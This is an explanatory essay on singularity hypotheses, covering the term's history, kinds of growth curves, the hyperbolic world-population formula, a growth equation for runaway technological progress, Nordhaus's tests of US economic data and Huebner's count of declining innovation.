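# The technological singularity and the social conditions it would require

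## What a singularity hypothesis claims

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. A singularity hypothesis is the claim that some quantity, usually machine intelligence or economic output, will keep accelerating until that point arrives. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no ordinary value. The function 1/x has a singularity at zero, because it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero.

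### The history of the term

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to found computer science, seems to have been the first to apply the word "singularity" to technology. Ulam (1958), a friend and fellow mathematician, recalled the conversation in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. It was about the ever faster progress of technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

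The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it stayed docile enough to tell them how to control it.

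Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, combined von Neumann's word with Good's mechanism. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first use of the idea in print to January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. The version that people still cite is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk he gave at a NASA symposium. It lists several routes to superhuman intelligence, including computers that "wake up", biological improvement of the brain, and links between people and computers so close that the pair counts as one mind. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

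The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted human-level artificial intelligence in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Kurzweil extrapolates from long-term trends, above all in computing power. Good, by contrast, expected the trend to break once machines took over design. By July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, was saying that the world was already in the singularity. Whether he is right depends heavily on which of these claims he means.

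### A quantity and a break in history

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) defines a singularity hypothesis in three parts, following Eden, Moor and colleagues in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays for and against. Such a hypothesis names a quantity, predicts that its growth will accelerate, and predicts that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Eden (2016), on the *Singularity Hypotheses* blog, gives a narrower list whose first item is superintelligence. Thorstad's version doesn't specify the quantity, so it can also cover claims about the economy.

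The quantity in Good's argument is the general intelligence of machines that improve themselves. (Eden and his co-editors also count a second scenario, in which people enhance their own minds until they are no longer human in the usual sense.) A prediction that a machine will be a thousand times more intelligent than a person can't be true or false without a scale for intelligence, and there is no scale that everyone accepts. Thorstad, a sceptic, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea, and asks for clarification only when machines are said to become millions of times more intelligent than people.

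The economic version concerns output, the goods and services that the world produces in a year, measured at constant prices. Output has a clear unit, and estimates of it go back centuries. Thorstad sets aside economic claims of this kind because he considers them weaker than the ones he attacks. He calls them highly contentious but thinks they deserve serious consideration.

Either version of the hypothesis could be true without the other. Suppose a machine in a single data centre redesigns itself over a few months and ends up far cleverer than its makers. World output might hardly change in that time, because factories and power stations take years to build. Output could also accelerate for a century because there are more researchers and better tools, even if no machine ever outthinks a human being. Evidence for one version is therefore only partial evidence for the other, and an argument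 against self-improving machines may not refute the economic claim.

A singularity hypothesis also claims a discontinuity, which Vinge described in 1993 as a point at which our models must be discarded. In his 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he compared our grasp of events beyond it to a flatworm's grasp of opera. This comparison doesn't specify how much growth it would take to get there. Thorstad cites some defenders who are more specific. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level, and the philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Economic versions have no agreed threshold. The size of the discontinuity determines how long the acceleration must last, and a short burst of very fast growth would not be enough.

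### Four kinds of growth

"Accelerating" growth can mean that a quantity increases by a larger amount each year, or that its percentage growth rate rises. If a quantity goes from 1 to 2 in one year and from 2 to 4 in the next, its growth accelerates in absolute terms because the second increase is twice as large as the first. Its percentage growth rate stays the same because it doubles both times. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so it accelerates only in the absolute sense.

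Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so neither the yearly increase nor the percentage growth rate rises. In hyperbolic growth, both rise as the quantity gets bigger. Logistic growth, which follows an S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

In the table below, each kind of growth starts at 1 with an initial rate of 2 per cent a year. After t years, the linear value is 1 + 0.02t, the exponential value is e^(0.02t), and the hyperbolic value is 1/(1 − t/50). The S-curve has a ceiling of 10.

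| Year | Linear | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 1.80 | 2.13 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 1.98 | 2.48 | 2.66 | 50.00 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 5.06 | 7.39 | no value |
| 200 | 5.00 | 9.04 | 54.60 | no value |

After ten years the highest figure is only about 4 per cent above the lowest. Estimates of the size of a past economy can easily be off by more than that, so ten years of data could fit any of the four curves. The S-curve and the exponential are even harder to tell apart, because they differ by less than 5 per cent after forty years. The S-curve also accelerates in absolute terms for almost a century, with each year's gain larger than the last, until the value reaches half its ceiling of 10.

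In the hyperbolic column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, and the infinite series adds up to 50 years. The growth rate is 2 per cent times the current value, which makes it 2 per cent in year 0, 10 per cent in year 40 and 100 per cent in year 49. A loop in which better technology raises output, and output pays for more research, can generate this kind of growth if its returns are strong enough.

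The timing depends heavily on the assumed growth curve. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold if it grew at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. Most writers on the intelligence explosion assume faster growth than either. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is one of the main defences of the hypothesis, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level before month 18, and goes to infinity at month 18.

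### What an infinite answer means

No one will ever count an infinite number of people or dollars. When a formula gives infinity for a date on the calendar, something has gone wrong with the formula, and the history of population forecasts gives a clear case. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* on the growth of world population since the year 1. They found that it had followed a hyperbola. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give the fitted curve, which with population in millions is roughly

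N = 215,000 / (2026 − year).

The formula gives 1.7 billion people for 1900, when the true figure was about 1.6 billion, and 4.2 billion for 1975, when it was about 4 billion. That is an impressive fit for so simple a formula, but it then gives 8.3 billion for 2000, some two billion too many, and 36 billion for 2020. The paper's title put the day of infinite population at Friday, 13 November 2026. In October 2026, weeks before that date, the world population is a little over eight billion. Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection in which it flattens out at around 11 billion by 2100. Growth that had looked hyperbolic for centuries now looks more like the lower part of an S-curve.

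Bellina and colleagues add a mathematical reason to distrust the date at which the model reaches infinity. A smooth hyperbola assumes that growth is continuous, but people and inventions arrive in whole units, over intervals of some definite length. If we write the same model in discrete steps, each step adds a finite amount, so growth is still explosive but the total stays finite at every date.

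The fitted dates are also unstable. Bellina and colleagues repeat an observation from the 1960 paper that Charlemagne, with data up to the year 800, would have placed the singularity about 300 years ahead of him, and Napoleon about 30 years ahead. Another fit, to output per head, gave 2005. Writers who fit hyperbolas to lists of milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet, get dates such as 2027 and 2029. I put little weight on those dates because they depend on what the compiler thought worth listing. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has noticed a similar speeding up in 40,000 years of human history, but in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2012) he wondered whether it was only a by-product of how people allocate memory to past events.

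The simple models contain no shortages, wars or limits of any kind, so the infinite date cannot be used to predict when growth will crash or slow down. Some people mistakenly read it as such a forecast, reasoning that growth has to slow or stop before it becomes impossible.

None of this refutes the hypothesis, because a defender can give up the claim that growth becomes infinite and still claim that it accelerates. In the table, the hyperbolic quantity has grown fiftyfold by year 49. If that quantity were world output, most people would call the result a break in history, whatever happened in year 50. But the growth would have to continue long enough to produce such a break.

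### The society in the background

Eden and his co-authors set out what they call the Argument from Acceleration, an inductive argument developed by advocates of the singularity. These advocates observe that technological progress has been accelerating for a long time, and they see good reasons to expect the acceleration to continue for at least several more decades.

The second premise is about people as much as machines. Computing power increases when firms pay for new chip factories, universities train engineers, and governments allow the work. Singularity hypotheses usually include the unstated assumption that society will keep doing these things. Extrapolating from past data builds in this assumption, because the data come from years when people were funding and doing research.

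Vinge at least gave a reason for the assumption. He argued in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage in trade and war that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first. This argument has some force against the idea that prohibition could prevent a singularity, but much less against the idea that a general breakdown could. Competition gives rival states a motive to do research, but they can do little of it if they can no longer pay their scientists or keep the power on. Competition can also lead to a war that destroys laboratories.

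Von Neumann seems to have been less confident that science would continue. Just before the famous remark about a singularity, Ulam records von Neumann's fear that "the present curiosities in science may cease" and that very different things might occupy people's minds. His own career shows how much scientific work can depend on circumstances. As a young lecturer in Germany, he worked out that some forty people of his rank could expect three professorships between them over the next three years. He also felt that coming political events would make intellectual work very difficult. He took a post at Princeton. When he visited Europe in later summers before the war, he found scientific work almost impossible because of the political tension.

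There are, then, two quite different ways for a singularity to fail to arrive, and Vinge described both in his 2007 talk.

One challenge is that existing technology could run out of room for improvement. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, said the singularity requires exponential growth in hardware to continue at least long enough to create our successors. In a scenario he sketched in 2007, nobody ever learns to write software that makes full use of powerful machines. Large projects fail, and demand for better hardware falls. Manufacturers then slow their improvements, even though no physical barrier has stopped them, and research on new materials stagnates. He called this the Age of Failed Dreams. Even without a software problem, refinements of existing technology may bring smaller and smaller gains, so that growth levels off before the singularity.

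The other possibility is that society fails first. Vinge called this the Wheel of Time, a repeating cycle in which sooner or later a great disaster makes civilisation collapse or falter, and a recovery follows. He admitted that we know almost nothing about how severe these collapses would be or how long they would last, except that the worst could kill everyone. He still thought a singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but among the futures without one, he found these cycles much more plausible than a long and peaceful golden age.

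Assessing the first challenge requires data on how much progress a given amount of research produces, while assessing the second requires the history of wars, institutions and collapses. Each challenge also makes the other worse. Vinge pointed out that if technology stalls, the threats of war and environmental damage remain, and humanity has to live with them for longer. A society in disorder can spare less for research, which delays any singularity.

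## The feedback loop that would make growth run away

The economic version of the singularity hypothesis depends on a feedback loop in which better technology funds the research that improves it further. This loop may produce runaway growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, but it may also produce only exponential growth or even a slowdown. A short equation from growth economics gives the condition for runaway growth.

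### The condition for runaway growth

Let A be the level of technology, which economists measure by how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Its growth over time is

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ.

The left-hand side is the yearly improvement in technology. R is research effort, which could be the number of scientists or the money that pays for them. The constant δ (delta) stands for everything else that makes research productive, such as good training or easy access to other people's results.

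The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases with research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, progress less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects the next discovery. It is positive when old inventions help with new ones, as microscopes helped medicine, and negative when researchers have already made the easy discoveries and the remaining ones take more work.

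Research effort depends on technology too, because a more productive economy can afford more of it. Suppose that R rises in proportion to A^m. If m is 1, a doubling of technology doubles research effort, and if m is 2, it quadruples it. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k A^p, with p = λm + φ,

where k collects the constants. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = k A^(p−1). If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as technology improves. Progress never hits a ceiling, but it slows in percentage terms. If p equals 1, A drops out of the formula and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and growth is hyperbolic.

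The date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity follows from solving the equation:

A(t)^−(p−1) = A(0)^−(p−1) − (p−1)kt.

The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero after 1/(g(p−1)) years, where g is today's growth rate. At that point A is infinite. If growth today is 2 per cent a year and p = 1.5, this takes 1/(0.02 × 0.5) = 100 years. The table shows how the growth rate changes over that period, in per cent a year.

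| p | Today | Year 25 | Year 50 | Year 75 | Year 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |

A loop barely strong enough to make growth run away would take a very long time to do so. With p = 1.1, it would take 500 years, and m and k would have to stay constant throughout.

The same equation can describe Good's self-improving machine. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumes that machines improve at a constant percentage rate while people design them, and that p jumps to 2 once machines surpass their designers and take over the work. He measures machine intelligence by processor performance, which he assumes doubles every 18 months, and calculates that it would become infinite about 2.2 years after the takeover.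 He offers this only as an illustration, and processor performance is a crude stand-in for intelligence. The value p = 2 is also an assumption. Present-day data can't test it because, as Kendiukhov points out, one can always choose a k that makes a formula match the current growth rate, just as all three rows in the table start at 2 per cent.

He also describes a borderline case in which the rate of improvement depends only on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. Percentage growth then keeps rising forever, but intelligence stays finite at every date. A rising growth rate is therefore necessary for intelligence to become infinite by some date, but not sufficient.

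### Harder ideas and larger research budgets

One might expect the loop to fail because discoveries get harder. The Yale economist William Nordhaus gives a version of this objection: in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), he writes that growth economists have not taken unbounded growth seriously, partly because the models that produce it have no diminishing returns to research. (His other reason is that productivity growth has not accelerated.)

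Diminishing returns alone don't determine whether growth accelerates, however, because p also depends on m. If φ = −0.5 and λ = 1, a fourfold improvement in technology halves what each researcher achieves, whatever the value of m. When m is 1 (p = 0.5), research effort rises fourfold, so total progress per year doubles. But technology is now four times as advanced, so the growth rate halves. When m is 2 (p = 1.5), research effort rises sixteenfold and total progress eightfold, so the growth rate doubles.

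A value of m above 1 is quite possible, because better technology makes existing equipment more productive, and the extra output pays for more equipment, which raises output again. Suppose output is Y = A K^β, where K is all the inputs an economy can build or buy with its own output, and β (beta) measures how much output rises with them. If K grows in proportion to output and research gets a fixed share of output, then m = 1/(1−β). A β of 0.3 gives an m of about 1.4, a β of 0.5 gives 2, and m grows without limit as β approaches 1.

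Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, apply this reasoning to automated labour. At present a firm can use its profits to build more machines, but no economy can turn its output directly into more people. K therefore leaves out labour, and β is about 0.3 on the usual assumptions. If AI systems could replace workers, firms could build labour as well as machines. An economy could then double a factory's output by copying the factory and its staff, which would put β at or near 1.

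In the notation used here, their condition for hyperbolic growth is λ/(1−φ) + β > 1, which is equivalent to p > 1. For the first term they use 0.32, a US estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The sum is 0.62 with machines alone, too low for growth to run away, but automated labour raises it to about 1.32. Growth would run away at any β above 0.68, so this could happen even if copying a factory brought much less than double the output. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether an economy can turn output into labour, including the labour of researchers.

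AI may be able to automate most tasks but not all. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines that possibility, treating AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise the results, automating research could raise the growth rate or even produce a singularity under certain conditions. But growth could also stay modest even with nearly complete automation, because tasks that are essential but hard to improve hold back everything else. Economists call these Baumol effects, after William Baumol. For example, if every bridge needs a month of work by a human inspector, machines that pour concrete a thousand times faster won't produce a thousand times as many bridges.

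In Erdil and Besiroglu's example of such a bottleneck, people must still do 10 per cent of tasks, machines do the rest almost for free, and the tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another. Output then rises about a hundredfold and stops growing. That is growth of less than 5 per cent a year if the rise takes a century, but 58 per cent a year if it takes a decade. Aghion, Jones and Jones are right that a few tasks that are hard to automate can stop growth from running away, but the rise before then could still be large enough to count as a break in history.

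Automation could also raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. In another model, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology fixed and let the economy build digital workers for $15,000 each, a figure based on the price of computing and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. If people save a fifth of their income, output grows exponentially, by more than 30 per cent a year. Growth would be much slower if the brain performs ten times as much computation as they assume.

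Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise expect full automation to push growth towards the rate at which computing hardware accumulates, which they put at 20 to 30 per cent a year. At a constant 30 per cent a year, an economy would grow tenfold in about nine years, so the lack of further acceleration would matter little to most people living through it.

Erdil and Besiroglu think growth above 30 per cent is about as likely as not this century if AI that can replace human workers arrives. They warn against high confidence because the prediction applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

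### The loop that ran on people

For most of history, labour responded to output, because an economy that produced more food could feed more people. World population is the longest record of this kind of loop. The 1960 formula that put infinite population in November 2026 came from an equation of the same form as the one for technology. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot began with a population that grows at a constant rate, births minus deaths, and then let the rate depend on the size of the population. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population between the years 0 and 1958, and that the best fit had a p of about 2. This means that each person contributed more to growth when the population was larger.

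Animals don't usually multiply faster per head when they are more crowded, so the human pattern needs an explanation. The economist Michael Kremer offered one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). A larger population contains more potential inventors, and everyone can use what each of them invents, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. In a poor farming world, better techniques mostly support a larger population and leave people about as poor as before, as Thomas Malthus had argued. Population therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to its own size, and p is 2.

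Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison matters because a good fit to one curve can't establish its cause. Bellina and colleagues, for example, derive the same hyperbola by counting the possible pairs of people on Earth, a number that rises with the square of the population. That is hard to believe as an account of human reproduction, since extra people in Peru don't give a couple in Norway any more children, although an invention from Peru could help feed the children they have.

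In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) extended the exercise to world output and share prices. In their model, population follows an S-curve, which turns into a hyperbola if new technology raises the population ceiling faster than the population grows. They found growth faster than exponential in all their series and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. That range looks too narrow, because their simpler fit gave 2078 for population and 2067 and 2068 for two American share indices, and curves with the date fixed anywhere from 2030 to 2050 also captured the acceleration in population.

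Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already peaked, at 2.1 per cent a year in 1970. They interpreted the peak as the rounding-off expected near a singularity in any real system, and as a sign that the world was entering a new regime. But growth would also have peaked if the feedback loop had stopped working. The growth rate has fallen below 1 per cent since 1970. The world's population took 47 years to double from two billion to four billion, from 1927 to 1974, and then 48 years to double again to eight billion. For the year before its final date, the 1960 formula gives a population of some 200 billion, about 25 times the actual figure.

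The failure took a long time to become obvious. Umpleby, who followed the debate, published a note in 1987 titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms found the population ahead of the formula as late as 1994. (The rounded constants that Bellina and colleagues print give a somewhat higher curve, so the real figures fall below it earlier.) Yet by 1994 the growth rate had been falling for more than twenty years. Because the population had run ahead of the curve in the 1960s, it could grow more slowly than the formula required and still take decades to fall behind. Detecting a runaway loop, or the end of one, therefore requires checking the growth rate as well as the level.

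Falling birth rates broke the loop. As countries grew richer, fewer children died and parents chose to have smaller families, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Extra output then raised incomes per person instead of increasing the population. Growth slowed while food was becoming more plentiful, although many critics had expected it to stop when food or land ran out.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same change to explain why world output has accelerated over the last 10,000 years, yet income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. In his account, output once fed back into labour, capital and technology together, until the demographic transition took labour out of the loop. The equation gives a similar result. If φ is below 1 and the number of researchers grows at a rate n that no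 longer depends on technology, technological growth settles at λn/(1−φ). If n falls to zero, growth gradually fades.

### What people can change in the equation

The population case shows that m can change. It was high while parents turned extra food into surviving children, and it fell when they stopped. In the modern loop, m depends on how much of its gains a richer society puts into research, and on whether the research can absorb the money. Voters may prefer to spend the gains on pensions, firms may pay them out as dividends, and a government may forbid the research.

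The constant k depends on the share of output that initially goes to research and on conditions that make researchers productive, such as schools, open publication and the absence of war. In this model, a permanently smaller research budget only delays the singularity, whereas a budget that doesn't grow fast enough as society gets richer prevents it. In the example with φ = −0.5, λ = 1 and m = 2, initial growth of 2 per cent leads to infinity after 100 years. If society halves the share of output it gives to research, k halves, initial growth drops to 1 per cent, and the wait becomes 200 years. If m falls from 2 to 1.5 instead, p is exactly 1 and the model no longer reaches infinity at a finite date.

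Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that deliberate restrictions would hold. They cite England's attempt to keep its industrial techniques at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s to the 1840s, until the government gave up. This is fair evidence about a ban that one country imposes on something its rivals badly want, but weaker evidence about choices that most people make for their own reasons, as parents did when they had fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu also concede that some economists consider institutions more fundamental to growth than the number of workers or ideas. If those economists are right, a larger workforce alone, human or digital, may not make growth explode.

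### Nordhaus's search for warning signs

Nordhaus looked for early signs of an economic singularity in data for the United States. His model differs from the research loop because technology improves at a constant rate. Growth accelerates because fast-improving computers and software, which he calls information capital, take over production from labour.

Whether computers can take over from labour depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch from one input to another when relative prices change. If it is above 1, firms switch so heavily to information capital that its share of income keeps rising, and output eventually grows almost as fast as computing, then faster. Labour remains a bottleneck if the elasticity is below 1, and better computers eventually stop raising growth. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital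 that improves by 10 per cent a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

Economist Robin Hanson remarks in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation stays constant. In the limit, the growth rate rises exponentially, much as in Kendiukhov's logarithmic case. Output never becomes infinite at a finite date, so Nordhaus instead counts growth above 20 per cent a year as a singularity.

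He checks six signs on the production side of the economy. The 2017 version of his study gives these results.

| Expected sign | Finding for the United States | Time to a singularity if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | – |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative: peaked in the 1950s, about 1% a year in 2000–14 | – |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive: up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | About 100 years, give or take 20 |
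| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio has slowly fallen since 1960 | – |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive, but slow | More than 100 years |
| Fast productivity growth outside information technology, which would suggest that official figures miss the gains from computers | Negative | – |

Nordhaus also examined consumer spending in 89 categories since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their spending share, which slowed overall growth by about 0.1 per cent a year. Rapid progress in a few products had not sped up growth in the rest of the economy, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

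The tests give the strongest evidence against a singularity that is close and that grows smoothly out of present trends. The formula 1/(g(p−1)) implies that if infinity were twenty years away and p were 1.5, the economy would already be growing at 10 per cent a year, which would be easy to detect. The tests give much weaker evidence against a distant singularity. In the 100-year example, growth rises only from 2 to 2.2 per cent in the first decade, which is less than the ordinary difference between a good year and a bad one. The tests also can't detect a change in p that hasn't happened yet. If AI turned output into labour for the first time, Nordhaus's trends up to 2014 would not have predicted it.

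A journal published a later version under the same title (Nordhaus 2021). Readers who went through its tests in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* report much the same results. Productivity and wage growth were slowing when they should have been speeding up, and capital goods other than computers were getting cheaper only slowly. The two trends that did favour a singularity still needed about a century or more to produce one. One participant objected that the method relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very particular model of technological change.

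Later theory weakens one of the favourable signs. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, automation can raise wages while lowering labour's share of income. This happens whenever labour's share starts above the level at which wages would be highest. Nordhaus's simulation also combines rising wages with a rising share for capital. An economy without runaway growth can show both trends, so neither is good evidence that a singularity has begun.

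## Evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find

Nordhaus found no sign of accelerating growth in the American economy. Other researchers have counted inventions directly, or compared progress with the research effort behind it, and many of them conclude that new ideas are getting harder to find. Growth could still accelerate if research effort rose fast enough, as the growth equation shows, but a society would have to supply more researchers.

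### Huebner's count of innovations

Huebner (2005) made an especially pessimistic case in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*. A physicist at a US naval weapons centre who did the study independently of his employer, he argued that innovation per person peaked in 1873 and that technology is approaching an economic limit, the point at which further technology costs more than it is worth. For example, engineers could dig a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, but it would never pay for itself.

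Huebner started from a list of 8,583 important events in the history of science and technology, which Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans had published in 2004. He kept the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages and divided the number in each year by the world population. If technology had no limit, he reasoned, people would have more and more to build on, and this rate would rise exponentially. With a limit, the rate would rise, peak halfway to the limit and then fall towards zero, in a bell-shaped curve. He let the bell grow taller and narrower as population increased, and fitted it to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003:

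r = 15.11 P^0.3078 exp{−0.00001732 [P^0.3078 (t − 1832)]²}

Here r is the number of events a year per billion people, P is the world population in billions and t is the year. The curve peaks in 1873 and in 2024 falls below three, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. Multiplying r by P gives the number of events worldwide each year, and adding these up over all time gives the limit. By this calculation, technology had reached 85 per cent of its limit in 2004, and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038.

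The rate per person and the worldwide total behave quite differently. The table gives both, calculated from Huebner's formula.

| Year | World population (billions) | Events a year per billion people | Events a year worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 21 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 15.7 | 25 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |
| 2024 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 23 |

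The worldwide total keeps rising for about a century after 1873, and even the 2024 figure is slightly above the 1873 figure. A singularity depends on the total pace of progress, so the decline in the total since about 1980 is a bigger problem for the hypothesis than the decline in the rate per person, although it is based on barely twenty years of data.

Huebner acknowledged that world population includes many people in poor countries who contribute little to technology. He therefore made a separate count for the United States, dividing the number of patents US residents received each year by the US population. This rate peaked in 1916. According to Bailey's *Creative Accounting* (2005), it had halved by 1985 and then recovered to three-quarters of its peak by 1999. Huebner thought the series looked more like a bell curve than an exponential curve.

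Huebner also noticed that the worldwide rate tended to fall in wartime and rise in peacetime. It dropped during both world wars, and its highest ten-year average, around 1845, came in a decade that he describes as having no major wars. He didn't define a major war, though, and the United States and Mexico went to war in 1846. Newton developed calculus during another peak, in the peaceful years between the English Civil Wars and the War of the League of Augsburg. Huebner didn't test the pattern statistically. Finding out whether war caused the drops would require comparing places affected by a war with similar places that weren't.

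### Problems with the count

The first objection is to the list of events behind Huebner's figures. In *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler 2005), Ray Kurzweil calls the list arbitrary and therefore no measure of innovation at all. This goes too far, because the figures agree well with three indices that other people compiled for different purposes. Woodley made the comparison in a 2012 study, described in the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, and found a correlation of 0.865 for the index based on Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. But Murray's survey stops in 1950, so it can't confirm the later decline. Any list may also miss some important recent inventions, because historians need time to see which ones mattered.

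Huebner thought the list had the opposite fault of including too many minor events. It counts 37 events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, although only the first mission demonstrated a new technology. Those 37 are about 4 per cent of the events that his formula gives for the period, so removing them would make little difference. He didn't try removing every minor improvement, which might make a large difference.

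John Smart, who runs the Acceleration Studies Foundation and expects a singularity between 2040 and 2080, published a reply to Huebner. His main objection was that much modern progress goes unseen. He pointed out that a Ford Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars but have very different technology under the bonnet. He told Adler that more and more innovation consists of computation in design, supply chains and automated factories, which people no longer notice. Huebner answered that if historians of technology don't notice an innovation, it is probably minor.

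Smart gave another explanation in a reply excerpted in stbalbach (2005), *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, a thread on the forum MetaFilter. He said that people who already have enough housing and transport start to want improvements in entertainment, status and social life, which are harder to count. That may be true, but it also makes the claim of acceleration harder to check. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, suggested to Adler that it would be better to track capabilities such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He said that some of these had grown exponentially and others had not.

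Smart also updated the patent series and found that patents per head had returned to 95 per cent of their peak. He used different Patent Office tables from Huebner's, so the two sets of figures may not match exactly, but a rate that has nearly regained its peak is hard to fit to a bell curve. The recovery in patents is weaker evidence that invention itself recovered, because changes in patent law also affect how many patents people file.

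Dividing by world population causes a different problem, because most people do no research. If the population grows in countries that do very little research, Huebner's rate falls even though no researcher has become less productive. Huebner defended the choice as cautious. During the twentieth century, world output per head rose 9.6-fold and population only 3.8-fold, so dividing by output per head would have made innovation appear to fall even faster. His argument is reasonable if the aim is to compare results with resources. The physicist Theodore Modis, who wrote the other published reply, describes the finding in *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) as a decline in innovators as a percentage of the world population. A decline in that percentage doesn't tell us whether ideas have become harder to find.

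The weakest part of the study is the limit. A bell curve falls to nearly zero on both sides, so the events under it always add up to a finite total. Anyone who fits a bell curve will therefore find a limit, whatever the data. The data suggest that the rate per person has fallen, but they can't establish that it will fall to zero. If it had levelled off at five events a year per billion people, eight billion people would produce 40 events a year indefinitely. Huebner compared his curve only with exponential growth in the rate per person, not with the many possibilities in between.

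Modis agreed with Huebner that exponential change can't last, but he told Adler that the world's rate of change was at its peak, with as much change ahead as behind. On that view, 50 per cent of all progress was still to come in 2005 before technology reached its limit, compared with 15 per cent on Huebner's.

### Checking the forecast for 2024

Huebner projected that innovation per person would fall to its Dark Age rate in about 2024, but he did not claim that a new dark age would begin that year. He told Adler that today's larger population would still produce far more innovations than medieval people did, and he warned in his paper against treating the date as precise.

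To test even the general forecast, someone would have to extend Bunch and Hellemans's list beyond 2003 using the same standards of importance. Three events per billion people is about 24 events worldwide in 2024. A compiler with different standards could easily list hundreds, or only five, so that count wouldn't test the forecast. Even a faithful extension would require judging the importance of very recent events.

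The patent series is easier to check because the Patent Office publishes its counts. The counts show whether patents per head followed a bell curve, but not how important the patents were. Nobody can check whether technology reached 90 per cent of its limit in 2018, because nobody can observe the limit.

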